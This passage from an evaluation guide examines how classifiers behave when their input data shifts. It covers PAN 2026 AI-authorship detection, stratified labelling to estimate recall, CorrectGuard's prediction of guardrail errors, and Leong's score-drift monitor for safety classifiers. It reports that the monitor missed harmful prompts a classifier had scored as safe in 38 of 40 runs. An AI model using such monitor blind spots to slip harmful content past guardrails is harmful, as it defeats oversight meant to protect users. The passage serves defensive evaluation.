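One 2026 task at PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, was to decide whether a person or an AI system had written the solution to a problem. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an early classifier for this task that scored 0.97 macro-F1 on the validation data and 0.69 on the test data. All the training data came from mathematics, while 84 percent of the test data came from business, finance and coding. The validation data resembled the training data, so the validation score did not reflect this change in subject matter.

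The early classifier combined many decision trees, and some of its features were shortcuts. One was a "Final Answer" heading typical of the language model DeepSeek-R1. By Condrey's count, the heading occurred in 93.6 percent of the training texts and none of the test texts. Condrey argues that a feature absent from the test data contributes nothing there. It may do harm, because a classifier that has learned to associate the heading with AI could treat its absence as a sign of human authorship.

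Condrey removed five such features and added seven measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words used only once. The revised classifier scored 0.886 on validation and 0.690 on the test. The gap between the two scores was smaller than before, but only because the validation score was less inflated. The vocabulary measures could be computed for every test text, yet adding them raised the validation score by 17 points and the test score by only about 1.

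The team's final entry scored 0.85 and came first of nine, but it had two large language models classify each text and used the feature-based classifier only when they disagreed. The win is therefore not evidence that better features solved the problem.

On Condrey's second task, classifying AI reasoning as safe or unsafe, validation scores overstated test performance by 14 to 39 points but still gave some idea of which approaches were better. Across the four approaches with both scores, the correlation between validation and test scores was about 0.84. Condrey claims that the model with the highest validation score had the lowest test score, but the paper's table contradicts this. That model scored 0.834 on validation and 0.448 on the test, while two others scored 0.362 and 0.350 on the test.

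The company can copy one of Condrey's checks without any labels by counting how often each important feature occurs in recent reports and looking for features that have almost disappeared. If its classifier is a neural network that reads the text directly, it could do the same for typical headings, phrases and formats.

### Labelling live text

Before release, the company can run the classifier on incoming reports without acting on its output, and have people label a random sample. If accuracy is near 80 percent, 400 reports are enough to estimate it to within about 4 percentage points. After release, the company should label a new sample at regular intervals. The sample must include reports on which the classifier raised no alarm, because reviewing only the alarms can reveal false positives but not the cases the classifier missed.

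A random sample contains few examples of rare labels. To learn more about label E at the same cost, the company can label a larger share of the reports likely to carry it, then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each labelled report by the number of reports in its group divided by the number labelled in that group. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive, with the following results.

| Group | Reports | Labelled | E reports found | Weight | Estimated E reports |
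|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier chose E | 130 | 130 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Classifier chose another label but scored E above 0.05 | 870 | 300 | 105 | 2.9 | 305 |
| All others | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 30 | 90 |

The classifier found 100 of an estimated 495 E reports, so its recall is about 20 percent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 100 of 208, or 48 percent. With 730 labels, this design gives a recall range of roughly 17 to 26 percent. An ordinary random sample of the same size would contain only about 36 E reports and give a range of about 10 to 35 percent.

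The last group is the main source of uncertainty, since each of its three E reports stands for 30. Labelling this group yields few E reports, but without it the company would never learn about those to which the classifier gives a very low probability of being E. The company also has to choose the groups and sample sizes before it sees the labels, and record the weights so that it can use the same sample to estimate accuracy over all reports.

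Privacy rules sometimes forbid anyone to read live text. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studies this case for guardrails, which are classifiers that screen text going into or out of an AI system. It trains a second model on public labelled datasets to predict whether each of a guardrail's decisions is correct, then tests that model on a dataset left out of training.

Averaged over 13 datasets, the three guardrails were right in 58, 68 and 69 percent of cases. The best versions of the second model, which used GPT-5.4 with a few labelled examples, correctly judged whether the guardrails' decisions were right in 84, 79 and 83 percent of cases. A guardrail has only two outputs, so calling one wrong amounts to choosing the other, and the second model is therefore another classifier with its own errors. Depending on the guardrail and the prompt, it did better than trusting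 every guardrail decision in only 6 to 11 of the 13 datasets.

When the second model could see only a scrambled numerical representation of the text, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.1. Faulkner and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells guardrails, and they acknowledge that the method is not a reliable monitor in all cases. A company could ask some users for permission to read and label their texts, though those who agree may not be typical users.

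### What a score monitor can detect

Labelling takes time, so many companies also watch the classifier's scores for sudden changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor of this kind on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set by computing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

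D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit that Leong set using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind. All 800 runs raised an alarm, and Leong counted 694 of them, or 86.8 percent, as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream without any change. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. Leong regenerated these results after correcting two errors in the code, which moved the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

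False alarms occurred on 2 to 9.5 percent of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier. Each stream had 500 prompts, so a service that receives 50,000 harmless prompts a day might have about two to ten false alarms a day.

The changes in this experiment were large and abrupt. In most cases, the stream switched from harmless to harmful prompts, which a good classifier should score higher. An alarm in these cases may show that the classifier is working correctly. As Leong says, the experiment measures how well the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy.

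A monitor can also miss a classifier's failures. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts that one of the classifiers scored as safe and added them to its stream in 40 runs. The monitor missed the change in 38 of those runs, since most of the wrong scores looked just like correct scores for harmless prompts.

Small changes are also hard to detect. In simulations with artificial scores, a change had to affect about 20 percent of the stream before the monitor detected it in 80 percent of runs. If label E grows from 1 to 5 percent of reports and nothing else changes, the true difference between the score distributions is at most 0.04, below the alarm limits of 0.19 and 0.29 in one of Leong's comparisons. Two methods that add up small deviations over time detected a change affecting 4 percent of the stream, but only after more than 900 prompts.

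Ordinary variety in the traffic also raised the false-alarm rate, which went from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources. Leong brought it down to 2.6 percent by setting the limit using a representative mixture. For one of the two methods that add up deviations, two runs of nominally the same experiment gave false-alarm rates of 100 and 6.6 percent, and Leong could not explain the difference.

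The company should therefore set its alarm limits using ordinary reports from all its sites, and label a new random sample immediately when an alarm goes off. It should keep labelling its regular samples on schedule even if there has been no alarm.

### What a benchmark report must state

Readers can check inferences like these only if the people who publish a benchmark state the following:

- the intended use, the change the test imitates, and how the designers split the data and handled copies and related texts
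- which datasets, domains and cut dates they considered, and whether they chose any of them because performance fell
- the number of examples of each label in training and test, by domain and period, with the cutoff for rare labels
- who or what wrote and labelled the texts, how often annotators agreed, and when the training text of any pretrained model ends
- which data they used to choose settings and thresholds, how many settings they tried for each method, and how often they looked at test results
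- the formula for each score, including the treatment of labels absent from the test set
- recall and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, with the base rate in the test set and the one expected in use
- results for each domain, period and group of labels, with intervals and the number of training runs
- the score of a comparison classifier trained on the new domain or period, or the reason there is none
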